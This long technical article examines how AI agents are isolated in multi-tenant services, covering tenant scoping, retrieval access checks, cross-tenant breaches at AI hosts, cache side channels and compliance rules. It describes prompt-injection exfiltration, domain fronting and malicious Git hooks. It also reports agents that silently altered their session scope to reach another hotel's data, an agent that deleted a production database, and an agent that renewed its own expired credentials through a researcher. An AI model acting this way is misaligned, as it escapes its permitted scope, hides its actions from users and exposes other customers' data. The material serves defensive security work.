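Whether these 26 cases were leaks is debatable, because the user was entitled to see both hotels' data and had asked for the comparison, which a manager might well need. The cases show that an entitlement check doesn't keep an agent to its current task, which is a weaker finding than a breach.

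The trials with obvious injections are better evidence of danger. The attacker's text was either disguised as a system directive or placed in a guest's note. With the first version, the injections obtained another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials, and the results depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 27 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models complied in none of their 56 trials. Switching models could therefore change an operator's risk a great deal, even if the operator's own code stayed the same.

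In the second version, the model could not ask the tool for another hotel's data. However, in 12 of the 56 trials with the ordinary-sounding request, the agent got the data anyway by changing the record of which hotel its session covered. The test setup had left that record unprotected. None of the 12 agents told the user about the change. Removing the parameter therefore works only if the agent cannot change whatever replaces it.

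The standing instruction also prevented every leak in 33 trials. Fifteen trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had declined even without the instruction. The 18 trials with Claude are more informative, because Claude had complied every time in the first version. The instruction clearly helped, but it is still only text, and other text in the prompt could override it. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

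### Enforcing the limit in the database

The researchers' employer runs a hotel-management service whose production system protects the scope with a signature. The login service writes each user's tenants into a token and signs it, so any later change makes the signature invalid. The deployed server rejected all seven kinds of bad request the team tried, including ones with altered or unsigned tokens. During development, though, the code that reads the token accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, so group names that looked different to an administrator could all give access to the same tenant.

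But a token that lists 40 clients lets the agent reach the data of all 40. Baig and colleagues aim to limit the agent to what its user is entitled to access, and they acknowledge that this does not limit it to one tenant. In their experiment, each session covered a single hotel, which is stricter than what they claim for production.

For the stricter version, the accounting company could issue a token for the bakery alone after the accountant selects the bakery in the ordinary interface. Podala Narasimha describes a standard way to narrow a token, in which a gateway exchanges the user's token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent. Each tool then allows only what both may do. An accountant who wanted to compare two clients would have to select both, outside the conversation with the model.

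The server must then filter every database query by the scope. If each tool's programmer adds the filter separately, one will eventually forget, and the query will return other tenants' rows without an error. Baig and colleagues compare two ways to avoid this.

The stronger approach puts the filter in the database. The agent's database account can read only filtered versions of the tables, so a query that would bypass the filter fails. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature for this called row-level security. MySQL, which the hotel service uses, does not, so the researchers had to build a substitute.

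The weaker method sends every query through one module of the application, which adds the filter and refuses queries from anywhere else. The module's account can still read everything, so any code that bypasses the module can reach every tenant's data. The production system uses this method because changes to its database need approval. The researchers tested the stronger method on a local copy.

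A service that filters only the main table by tenant can still leak data. The hotels' reservations link to a shared registry of guests, and in one of these links, 15.72% of the rows pointed to another tenant's record. Every such record the researchers inspected contained a name and telephone number. A query that filtered the reservations but not the guest lookup would have disclosed these details.

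Filtering by a list of tenants can also be very slow. A database index lets MySQL go straight to one tenant's rows, but the obvious ways to check a row's tenant against a list make MySQL read the whole index instead. One such query for three tenants took 5.8 seconds, and 0.1 seconds after the researchers rewrote it to look up each tenant in turn. The rewrite helps only where a table has an index on the tenant, and about a fifth of the tables they checked had none.

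The table gives median query times for entitlements of different sizes.

| Tenants in the entitlement | Filter in the application | Filter in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |
| 30 | 10,819 ms | Not measured |

When a query covered somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, MySQL changed how it ran the application's queries, and they became almost ten times slower. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a missing index combining the tenant with the marker for deleted rows, but they could not add one to check. On that system, an accountant with 40 clients would wait more than ten seconds for a query. A token limited to one client would avoid most of the delay and most of the risk.

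Opening a new database connection for each request added another 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, though part of that delay came from a private network link. The team accepted the delay because a reused connection can carry one user's scope over to the next, much like a used sandbox returned to the pool. After measuring the delay, they now think that reusing connections with a reliable reset is worth reconsidering. All these timings come from one hotel system, and another database would give different ones.

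### Searching a shared collection

Agents also find information by searching documents. The operator typically splits the documents into passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This ranks passages by relevance and ignores who owns them. If another firm's memo on flour prices is the best match for a question about the bakery, the search will return it first.

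Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. A search for user u with query q should return a document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. They tested the second condition on a collection with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and 100 documents for each. In every configuration they sent 300 queries in which one tenant's user looked for another's documents. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one passage that the user should not have seen. With the check, none did.

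The high leak rate is expected because the queries asked for other tenants' documents and no check blocked them. The result with the check is more useful because it does not depend on the model. The check runs before any passage reaches the model, so an attacker who gets the model to ignore its rules still can't obtain other tenants' data. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompt injections, which obtained other tenants' data in 62% to 80% of cases without the check and in none with it.

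The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, mostly from contacting the login server. A user would not notice this, because the hosted model took three to seven seconds to answer. Running the agent's loop on the server added about three seconds in a test that waited for complete answers. That delay is worth accepting because a user can tamper with a loop that runs on their own computer and skip the check.

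The timing of the filter also affects the quality of the results. Some search software finds the closest passages from all tenants first and then discards those the user may not see. In one test of this method, the software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, to allow for the discards. It found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because nearly all the passages it fetched belonged to other tenants. No data leaked, but the accountant would have concluded that the bakery had no relevant documents. Arceo and Narsing recommend software that applies the filter during the search.

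Both researchers work at Red Hat, and they tested the open-source framework that their paper presents. Their guarantee holds only if the login system assigns each user to the right tenant and each document gets the right label when it arrives. It does not cover insiders, a compromised server, or leaks through timing and caches.

### Cross-tenant failures on AI platforms

AI hosting companies have failed several times to keep their customers separate, and only one of the failures described here depended on a flaw in the container software itself. The security company Wiz found most of them by signing up as a customer and uploading hostile code. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws, but the companies fixed what it reported.

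In 2024, Wiz uploaded a model to Hugging Face in a file format that can run code when someone loads it. A credential failure let Wiz obtain the host machine's identity from inside its own container, and with it secrets that gave access to other parts of the cluster. Wiz also found an authorization failure in the system that builds customers' applications. Many customers shared one store of container images, and the store did not restrict each customer to its own images, so Wiz could read or overwrite all of them.

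Replicate, which also hosts models, had a flaw in its network isolation. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz researchers ran code in their own container on Replicate and could not easily escape it. But the container shared a network connection with a trusted helper program, which exchanged unencrypted messages with a queue of many customers' requests. The researchers showed they could read the prompts and results in that queue and change the answers.

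Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, acknowledges that the engineers knew they needed to encrypt the traffic but thought the containers' network isolation gave them more time. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the containers' special network privileges within a day of talking to Wiz and later encrypted the traffic. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

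*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk by Ben Sasson (2025), describes a flaw that let a malicious container image open the host's file system, and uses Replicate as a case study. This time the container boundary failed, and an attacker could again reach other customers' prompts through the shared queue. A microVM around each customer's container would probably have contained the attack.

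Network controls also failed in SAP's AI Core service. SC Media reports that Wiz, as an ordinary customer, got past the software that controlled network traffic and reached SAP's internal network. SecurityWeek reports that five flaws exposed customers' data and their credentials for other cloud services. SAP fixed the flaws in May 2024. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are especially prone to such problems because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code.

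Asana, which makes project-management software, had set up an MCP server so that customers' AI tools could read their projects. On June 4, 2025, it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another, according to a customer notice quoted in UpGuard (2025). No hostile code was involved. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

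Asana took the server offline from June 5 to June 17. SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the bug to incomplete enforcement of access controls, although the journalist Lyons notes that Asana's incident report does not explain the coding error. A sandbox around each customer's agent would not have helped, because the server could return the wrong organisation's data through its normal interface.

### Shared model caches

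Firms usually share the model too, since a separate copy for each would cost too much. Answering one firm's question does not change the model, but the software around it often saves results for reuse. As the model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each piece of text, which the server can keep in a KV cache. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and answers sooner.

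Sharing a KV cache between tenants creates a timing side channel, as sharing a processor cache does. If an attacker sends a prompt that begins with a guessed sentence, an unusually fast answer would suggest that another customer had recently sent the same sentence. The attacker must already have guessed the text almost exactly, so stealing a ledger this way would be very slow, but the attacker might be able to confirm that a firm has a particular client. Zhang and colleagues warn against sharing KV caches between tenants, though they did not measure this kind of leak.

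The operator can prevent it by storing each cached result under the customer's name and reusing it only for that customer. The assistant's standing instructions contain no customer data, so they can stay in a shared cache, which preserves much of the saving. Caches of finished answers and search results need this separation even more, because a mistake there gives another customer the text itself without their having to guess it.

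## What do compliance rules require?

Laws and contracts govern how the software company handles the payroll records, card numbers and patients' bills in some of its customers' ledgers. A rule can name a technology, such as a virtual machine. It can also require evidence, such as a log or a test report, or an outcome, such as keeping medical records confidential, and leave the method to the company. Most of the rules below require both an outcome and evidence but don't mention sandboxes. The company usually has to work out that the outcome calls for a sandbox and record its reasons for an auditor.

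### The NIST catalogue

NIST, the US government's standards institute, comes closer than most rule-makers to naming a technology. US federal agencies choose security controls from its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), and often require their contractors to meet them. An agency starts from a baseline for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, adds optional enhancements and fills in the blanks NIST left in the text. A control therefore binds an organisation only once the organisation, or someone with authority over it, has selected it. A minor update in August 2025 did not change any of the controls discussed here.

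An ordinary operating system can probably meet the process isolation control (SC-39) without a sandbox. The control reads, "Maintain a separate execution domain for each executing system process." NIST explains that separate address spaces can achieve this. They stop one program from writing into another's memory, and ordinary operating systems have provided them for decades. A script running as a normal process beside the accounting application would therefore probably pass. VMware considers that its application platform meets the control with Linux containers. myctrl.tools' *SC-39 Process Isolation* shows the control in all three baselines, so nearly every federal system has to meet it. An optional enhancement calls for hardware separation, which the memory-management hardware in a standard processor can provide.

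SC-4 is more useful. It requires organisations to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources", which mainly concerns information one user leaves behind for the next. It therefore applies to used sandboxes that return to a pool and to workspaces that persist between clients. A good way to meet it is to run each session in a fresh microVM that the host destroys afterwards.

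SC-4 does not cover covert channels, in which a program manipulates a shared resource or its timing to get information past a restriction. An operator could probably satisfy SC-4 while leaving processor side channels open. Under a separate control, SC-31, organisations look for covert channels and estimate how much data each could carry. NIST acknowledges that organisations usually can't eliminate these channels without a significant loss of performance.

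SC-7 covers network boundaries. One enhancement denies all traffic by default and allows exceptions, as in the minimum specification for an interpreter. Another requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration (the removal of data from the system) and to test whether its safeguards work. NIST's suggested methods include disconnecting outside networks except when someone needs them, and watching for unusual volumes of traffic. PromptArmor's attacks on spreadsheet assistants exploited failures to prevent exfiltration. A sensible test for an agent would be to hide an instruction in a ledger of invented figures and check whether any figures reach an outside server.

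The nearest thing to a sandbox requirement is in CM-7, the control on unnecessary functions, which has three relevant enhancements:

- CM-7(6) requires software that users install to run "in a confined physical or virtual machine environment with limited privileges". The organisation decides which software this covers.
- CM-7(7) concerns binary or machine-executable code that comes with little or no warranty, or without its source code. Such code may run only in a confined physical or virtual machine environment, and only with explicit approval from people the organisation has named.
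- CM-7(8) bans such code altogether, unless a senior official approves an exception for a compelling need.

It isn't clear that any of these covers the accountant's script. The accountant didn't install it, its source code is available because it arrives as readable Python, and it is debatable whether Python text is "machine-executable code". The warranty condition fits better, since model providers generally don't guarantee that generated code will work. On a plain reading, CM-7(7) does cover NumPy, one of the script's libraries, because NumPy contains compiled code and its licence disclaims all warranties. A company that adopted CM-7(7) would therefore have to confine the interpreter even if the script itself isn't covered, because the script runs in the same process as its libraries.

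Approval is harder because nobody can review every script an agent writes. The company would have to approve the sandbox template and its packages once, then treat each script as input to an approved interpreter. Some assessors may not accept that. CM-7(5), which allows only authorised software to run, creates the same difficulty. NIST mentions scripts among the things an organisation can authorise, but the organisation cannot list a script before the model writes it.

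A microVM clearly qualifies as a "virtual machine" under the enhancement's wording, but an ordinary container does not. gVisor has its own kernel but isn't normally a virtual machine, so an operator would need the assessor to accept it, even though it kept Copy Fail away from the host. This may seldom come up, because myctrl.tools' *CM-7(6) Confined Environments With Limited Privileges* shows no baseline for the enhancement, so it seems to bind only organisations that choose it.

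### Health, privacy and AI law

The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information in the United States. It applies to insurers, most healthcare providers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information for them. The legal definition includes accounting services, so the rule covers an accounting firm that works with a clinic's patient bills. It also covers the software company, as the firm's subcontractor.

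The rule sets outcomes and lets the company use any measures that reasonably and appropriately achieve them, given its size, its costs and the risks. Systems must give access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights", so the company has to decide what its agent may see, as it would for an employee. It must also record and examine activity in those systems, protect records from improper alteration, verify who is asking for them and guard them in transit. The main evidence of compliance is a written risk analysis, and the company must keep its documentation for six years.

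HIPAA's Security Rule labels some of its detailed specifications "required" and others "addressable". A company must adopt an addressable measure, such as encryption of stored records, if it is reasonable. Otherwise, the company must document why it isn't and use an equivalent if there is a reasonable one. The rule's one explicit isolation duty applies to clearinghouses, which convert medical bills between formats. A clearinghouse inside a larger organisation must protect its records from the rest of that organisation.

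In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much more specific version. It would make nearly every specification mandatory, including encryption, and would add network segmentation, vulnerability scans every six months and yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Segmentation divides a network into zones, so even this version would not require a sandbox around a script on a single machine. In its 2025 agenda, the department set May 2026 as the target for a final rule. The proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule, so an operator should check the current regulation before designing around either version.

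Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It applies both to the organisation that decides how to use personal data and to any company that processes the data on its behalf. Both must consider the cost, the purpose of the processing, the danger to the people concerned and "the state of the art". The article's examples of suitable measures include encryption and regular testing of whether the measures work.

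The reference to the state of the art means the standard rises as technology improves. Companies can now rent a microVM for each session from several suppliers. If a company ran model-written code on patients' data in an ordinary container, and an attacker escaped the container through a kernel flaw, the company would probably struggle to defend that choice to a regulator. This isn't written in any provision, and a regulator could reach a different view if the data were less sensitive.

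The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Prompt injection fits that description, although the article's examples are attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A sandbox can limit what an agent compromised by prompt injection does, but the agent may still give a false answer about a patient, which Article 15 also covers.

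The bookkeeping assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that helped decide who qualifies for public healthcare would be. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 32 of the GDPR already applies to the same patient data.

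### Rules on separating customers

Card companies impose their security rules by contract. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card data, and its Appendix A1 adds requirements for "multi-tenant service providers". According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, A1.1.1 requires logical separation between the provider's environment and its customers' environments, because an attacker in one customer's environment could otherwise compromise the provider and then other customers. WithPCI also says that A1.1.3 limits each customer's access to the resources allocated to it.

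The standard also requires evidence of these outcomes. A1.1.4, as quoted by WithPCI, requires the provider to confirm the separation by penetration testing at least every six months. According to WithPCI, multi-tenant providers must also either show customers evidence of penetration tests on the infrastructure they use or promptly let them run their own.

"Logical separation" could mean a container or a virtual machine. The PCI Security Standards Council's glossary lists both as forms of virtualization and does not rank them. Regular testing is a good way to find configuration mistakes, like the shared network at Replicate, but ordinary containers could have passed every six-monthly test in the years before anyone discovered Copy Fail.

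The glossary defines a multi-tenant provider as a company whose customers share servers, applications or databases, which seems to include the accounting assistant. On its website, the PCI Security Standards Council says Appendix A1 applies more narrowly, to services whose customers manage their own environment or control their own segment of a shared one. The appendix doesn't apply to a single platform where customers access only their own data and the provider manages all access. That exclusion probably covers the accounting assistant, but it might not if the company let each firm manage its own long-lived workspace.

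Asana's bug shows that a single platform can also expose one customer's data to another. PCI DSS doesn't require the appendix's six-monthly test of customer separation for such a platform, though the rest of the standard still applies. A software company that shares one database among hundreds of firms should run the test anyway.

The rest of the standard covers every component that connects to the systems holding card data or could affect their security. If the agent can query card numbers, the standard probably also covers its harness and the sandbox's host. A company can exclude other systems by segmenting its network, but the PCI Security Standards Council requires service providers that do this to test the segmentation every six months and after any change. Keeping card numbers away from the agent is often easier. The accountant can match payments using shortened numbers, so the software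 could remove the middle digits before a ledger reaches the sandbox.

The US Defense Department's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sets more exact separation rules, which depend on the data's impact level. In the 2017 edition, a provider at level 4, which covers controlled but unclassified information, had to show evidence of strong virtual separation between tenants. At level 5, which covers more sensitive unclassified information, logical separation was enough between defence and other federal tenants, but all other tenants had to be on physically separate equipment unless the department accepted an alternative as equally secure. Level 6, for data classified up to secret, required dedicated infrastructure.

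Under those rules, a microVM could separate two Army programmes from each other, but not an Army programme from an accounting firm. The department has since revised the guide, so a supplier needs to check the current edition. Neither kind of separation limits a credential that can open both programmes' files.

### Guidance written for agents

Of these rules, only the AI Act was written with agents in mind, and only to some extent. On May 1, 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published non-binding guidance specifically on agents (CISA, 2026).

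The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to "apply isolation where possible" and to put high-risk agents in separate domains, so that a failure in one does not spread. They also recommend running agents without write access to logs. In their example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The agencies advise that people review any request to delete logs and approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network.

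The agencies go further than sandboxing and tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On that advice, no sandbox would justify giving an agent patients' records. A good argument for this is that an agent can't analyse a record without reading it, so the record has to be inside the sandbox, where an injected instruction can make the agent misuse it.

The rest of the guidance is less absolute. It recommends putting high-risk agents in a separate domain, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed that sentence. The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access as evaluations justify it, and they cite the immaturity of current standards as a reason for caution. A fair reading is that sensitive work needs a specific justification. A clinic that uses an agent on patients' records should therefore explain in its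 risk analysis why it departed from the advice, because a regulator may well ask after a breach.

NIST is working on more detailed advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to write overlays for AI, including single agents and systems of several agents. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system. The project was called COSAiS until October 20, 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

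NIST has not yet published a draft of either. When it renamed the project, the only overlay draft on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. In the outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last of five and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. It also lists process isolation, system partitioning and exfiltration prevention as proposed controls for predictive systems. The agent overlays will probably include these controls too, but an operator can't yet cite an overlay to an auditor.

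### An agent that reads patient records

Suppose one of the accounting firm's clients is a clinic in Ohio. An insurer has paid less than the clinic billed, and the accountant asks the assistant to find out why. It has to read the bills, the insurer's replies and, for disputed treatments, part of the patient's record. The table matches the main HIPAA duties to controls and to evidence an auditor could inspect.

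| Duty | Control | Evidence for the auditor | What the sandbox contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give access only to authorised people and programs | A short-lived credential for this clinic alone | The database's access rules, and a test in which it refuses a request for another client | It keeps a script away from other sessions, but does not decide which records the credential opens |
| Record and examine activity | A gateway outside the sandbox logs each record the agent reads, and a person reviews the log | Log entries that name the accountant, the agent and the record; dated notes of reviews | Nothing, unless the host also logs what the sandbox does |
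| Prevent improper alteration | Read-only access to the originals; the script works on a copy | Permission settings, and a test in which an attempt to write fails | It limits damage to the copy |
| Verify who is asking | A login for the accountant and a separate identity for the agent | Login settings and records | Nothing |
| Protect records in transit | Encrypted connections, with no other network access | Network rules and the results of an exfiltration test | It enforces the network rules |
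| Dispose of records | The host destroys the sandbox; saved files have an expiry date | The host's record of each deletion | It removes working copies, but not copies elsewhere |
| Assess the risks | A written analysis that covers prompt injection | The dated document and the decisions that followed | Nothing, although the analysis may be the reason for having it |
| Have contracts with companies that handle the records | Business associate agreements | The signed agreements | Nothing |

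A sandbox helps most with the duties on alteration, transit and disposal. Meeting the access duty depends mainly on the credential's scope, and a sandbox makes little difference to four of the others.

If another company runs the model, that company receives whatever the script prints, including patients' information, so it needs a business associate agreement. The company that hosts the sandbox needs one too.

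HIPAA's Privacy Rule adds the "minimum necessary" standard, which limits the use of records for payment to what the task needs. A perfectly isolated sandbox that held each patient's entire history would break this standard, because a billing dispute seldom involves more than a few entries. A clinic can meet it with a narrow tool that returns only the disputed treatment and its notes. (The standard does not apply when a doctor requests records for treatment, so an agent that served doctors could have wider access.)

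The duty to report breaches makes the logs and the credential more important. HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor in that assessment is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. The clinic must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If an attacker misused the agent through an injected instruction, and a reliable log showed that the agent had read 12 records, the clinic might have to notify 12 people. Without the log, it might have to notify everyone whose record the credential could open. If the agent could edit its own log, an auditor would have little reason to trust that it had read only 12 records.

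For a clinic in Hamburg, Article 32 of the GDPR would require most of the same controls, and the company would also have to show that it tests them regularly. European patients can ask what data an organisation holds about them and, in some cases, have it erased. To answer such requests, the company would need to find their details in saved sessions and logs, which a sandbox can't help with.

### Attestation and confidential computing

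The sandboxes described so far protect the host from the code inside, but the host controls the sandbox's memory, so an administrator of the host could read the data there. A clinic may worry about this if it doesn't fully trust the cloud company that runs the host, or if a foreign government could order that company to hand over data.

Confidential computing uses the processor to stop the host from reading a program's memory. AMD and Intel both sell server processors that can do this for a whole virtual machine. AMD calls the feature SEV-SNP, and Intel calls it TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never gives to the host, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

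The clinic also needs to verify that it is dealing with such a machine, through a procedure called remote attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its initial contents, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the hash with a key that the clinic can trace to the manufacturer. The clinic checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends the key that decrypts its records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a form of remote attestation in which agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Some sandbox products, such as AWS Nitro Sandboxes, offer attestation.

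Attestation shows which software started, but not that the software is safe or what it will do. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an insurer's letter runs the same code as before, so the code's hash doesn't change. Encrypted memory doesn't stop that agent from sending records to any address the network policy allows. The model also needs attestation and encrypted memory, since the records reach it as ordinary text.

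The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from confidential machines, including keys for attestation. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not necessarily the operator, whom confidential computing is meant to keep out.

None of the rules discussed here requires confidential computing. It can help show that a company has reduced the risk from its cloud provider, but the company still needs a contract with the provider. In 2016 the US health department advised that a cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. The same would presumably apply to a cloud company that hosts an attested virtual machine.

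### On-premises deployment

Some organisations have to keep certain data in their own buildings or within their own country. Until recently, this often meant giving up the strongest closed models. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (December 2, 2026) announces that customers can now run Claude in their own data centres. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's premises. The equipment serves only that customer or a group the customer chooses, such as the agencies in a national programme.

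This meets a rule about where the data is, but an outside operator, AWS, still manages the machines. The assurance that its staff can't see the data depends on a design that Amazon calls "Zero Operator Access". Amazon is describing its own product, so a hospital would also want attestation or an independent audit. If several agencies share the equipment, they also need separation from each other, as they would in a public cloud.

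Moving an agent on-site also doesn't limit what it can reach. If a hospital runs the model and the agent on-site and keeps the records there, a script the agent runs may be on the same network as the payroll system, the pharmacy and the patient monitors. Hospitals often trust internal traffic more than external traffic, so a hijacked agent could do more harm there than from a cloud service with a single narrow connection to the records. The agent needs the same sandbox, network rules and limited credential on-site as it did in the cloud.

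## What harm can an agent do from inside a sandbox?

Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to reconcile the bakery's accounts, remove duplicate entries and email a summary to the owner. The software company has isolated the session well. It runs in its own microVM with a copy of the ledger, an email tool, and a token for the accounting database that gives access only to the bakery's records and expires in an hour. The token allows deletions because the assistant has to remove duplicates.

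A supplier's price list might contain a hidden instruction to send the company's ledger to an attacker's address. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the email tool with the ledger attached, and the mail server accepts the company's login and delivers the message. The attacker gets the ledger even though the guest kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the host all worked correctly.

An agent can delete valid records without any attacker involved. For example, a bakery pays its flour supplier the same amount every week, and the agent wrongly classifies a year of these payments as 52 copies of one payment. It sends the database a request to delete 51 of them. The database checks that the agent's token is valid and grants access to the bakery's records, then deletes the rows.

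A microVM controls which memory and devices a program can reach. It doesn't check whether a payment is real or whether a ledger is going to the right person. A component's "blast radius" is everything someone could read, change or damage by compromising it. For an agent, that includes whatever its tools and tokens can do outside the microVM. The agent can cause harm there through network traffic the operator allows, credentials it is allowed to use, and results that people or other programs later trust.

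### Traffic the operator allows

Egress is network traffic leaving a sandbox. The minimum specification for an interpreter blocks it by default, but many agents need some outside services, so operators usually write a list of permitted destinations. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes, allows unrestricted internet access by default, but customers can write such a list or block all egress. The full block includes DNS, the system that looks up a site's network address, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

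The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start with a profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else. If a project needs another domain, the developer adds it to a small file stored beside the code, where colleagues can see what has changed.

Such a list limits where an agent can send data, but usually not what data it can send. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, a site where developers share code. Docker's network proxy filters requests by domain, so an agent that is allowed to download a library from GitHub can also publish the user's passwords there. Some entries are also broader than they look. Docker warns that its own default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI.

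Domain fronting can let a program reach a site that a simple filter would block. Many websites share the same delivery network, and a program can open an encrypted connection in the name of a permitted site, then use it to request a different one. A simple filter misses this because it checks only the first name. Docker's proxy decrypts the traffic and also checks the second name, but Docker still describes domain fronting as an inherent limitation.

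Operators can also change the rules while a sandbox is running. Cloudflare (2026) supports this, with separate egress rules for each sandbox. The accounting company could allow package downloads while it prepares a sandbox, then block network access before loading the ledger.

None of these rules would have stopped the email, because the email tool runs outside the sandbox and its messages never pass through the sandbox's proxy. The company has to restrict the tool itself, and the safest way is to let the model write the message but not choose the recipient. The server would take the owner's address from the client's record, which the agent must not be able to edit. This would prevent the agent from sending the ledger to a stranger, though it could still send the owner the wrong figures.

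### Credentials the agent can use

A proxy outside the sandbox can add credentials to requests, as in Red Hat's design, so that code inside has no key to steal. Docker's *Credentials* describes a version in which the sandbox holds only a placeholder. When a program sends a request, the proxy finds the key for that destination and adds it before forwarding the request.

The key can still come back in a reply, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, removes keys from a host's replies, but only the keys it sends to that host. Its documentation advises users to attach a key only to hosts they trust not to return it. Varlock also withholds keys from sites that don't match a rule, but by default it still lets the agent connect to those sites. A credential proxy therefore doesn't replace an egress policy.

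In the bakery example, the proxy would also have attached a valid token to the request to delete 51 payments.

Short-lived tokens help mainly against theft. They do much less against an agent that misuses its own token, because software can do a lot of damage before even a one-hour token expires. Red Hat mentions a case in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, with no way to recover it.

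The token's permissions therefore matter more here than its expiry time. The accounting company could issue a token that lets the agent mark entries as duplicates but not delete them. The accountant would then review the marked entries and notice a year of flour payments among them. This safeguard takes some of the accountant's time, and it fails if the accountant approves the list without reading it.

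### Results that people and programs trust

A sandbox is useful only if something comes out of it. An accountant needs the ledger an agent has reconciled, and a programmer needs the code it has written. Once someone opens or runs these files elsewhere, the sandbox no longer confines them.

Docker's sandboxes for coding agents provide a direct route of this kind. The agent works in a microVM, but by default it shares the project's folder with the programmer's computer, so a file it changes in the sandbox also changes on the computer. Some of those files run automatically. A Git hook, for example, is a small program that can run whenever the programmer saves a new version of the code. If a hijacked agent wrote a malicious hook, the hook would run on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions.

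Docker advises users to review changes before running any modified code, and to check hooks separately because Git's usual list of changes leaves them out. Docker also offers a mode in which the agent works on a clone of the project.

Reviewers often miss harmful changes because they check whether the result works and not what changed. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* describes using Claude Code to move a blog with 146 posts and 6,024 images to new software. The author checked that the site built properly, looked right and loaded quickly, but did not read every altered file and had never opened the folder that contains Git hooks. The agent did nothing malicious, but these checks would probably have missed a malicious hook.

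Automated systems may run an agent's output without review. On March 19, 2026, attackers replaced 76 of the 77 labelled versions of a component that runs the security scanner Trivy in software build systems. For about 12 hours, any build system that requested one of those versions by its label ran code that searched the system's memory for passwords and keys. The Docker article traces the attack to a compromised build workflow with too much access, and doesn't blame an AI agent. But an agent with permission to publish software could spread malicious code in the same way.

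The accountant's risks are less dramatic. A returned spreadsheet may contain a formula that contacts an outside server when someone opens the file, as in PromptArmor's demonstrations. The company can prevent this by having a program outside the sandbox remove all formulas and return only values. Wrong figures are harder to catch. An accountant can check the total against the bank statement, but the total can be right even when payments are in the wrong categories, and that error may end up in the bakery's tax return.

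### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running.) In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from running it for a year.

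In the first design, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine. The engineers describe four failures that led them to change this, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read its own source code, worked out how to log in again, and got a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
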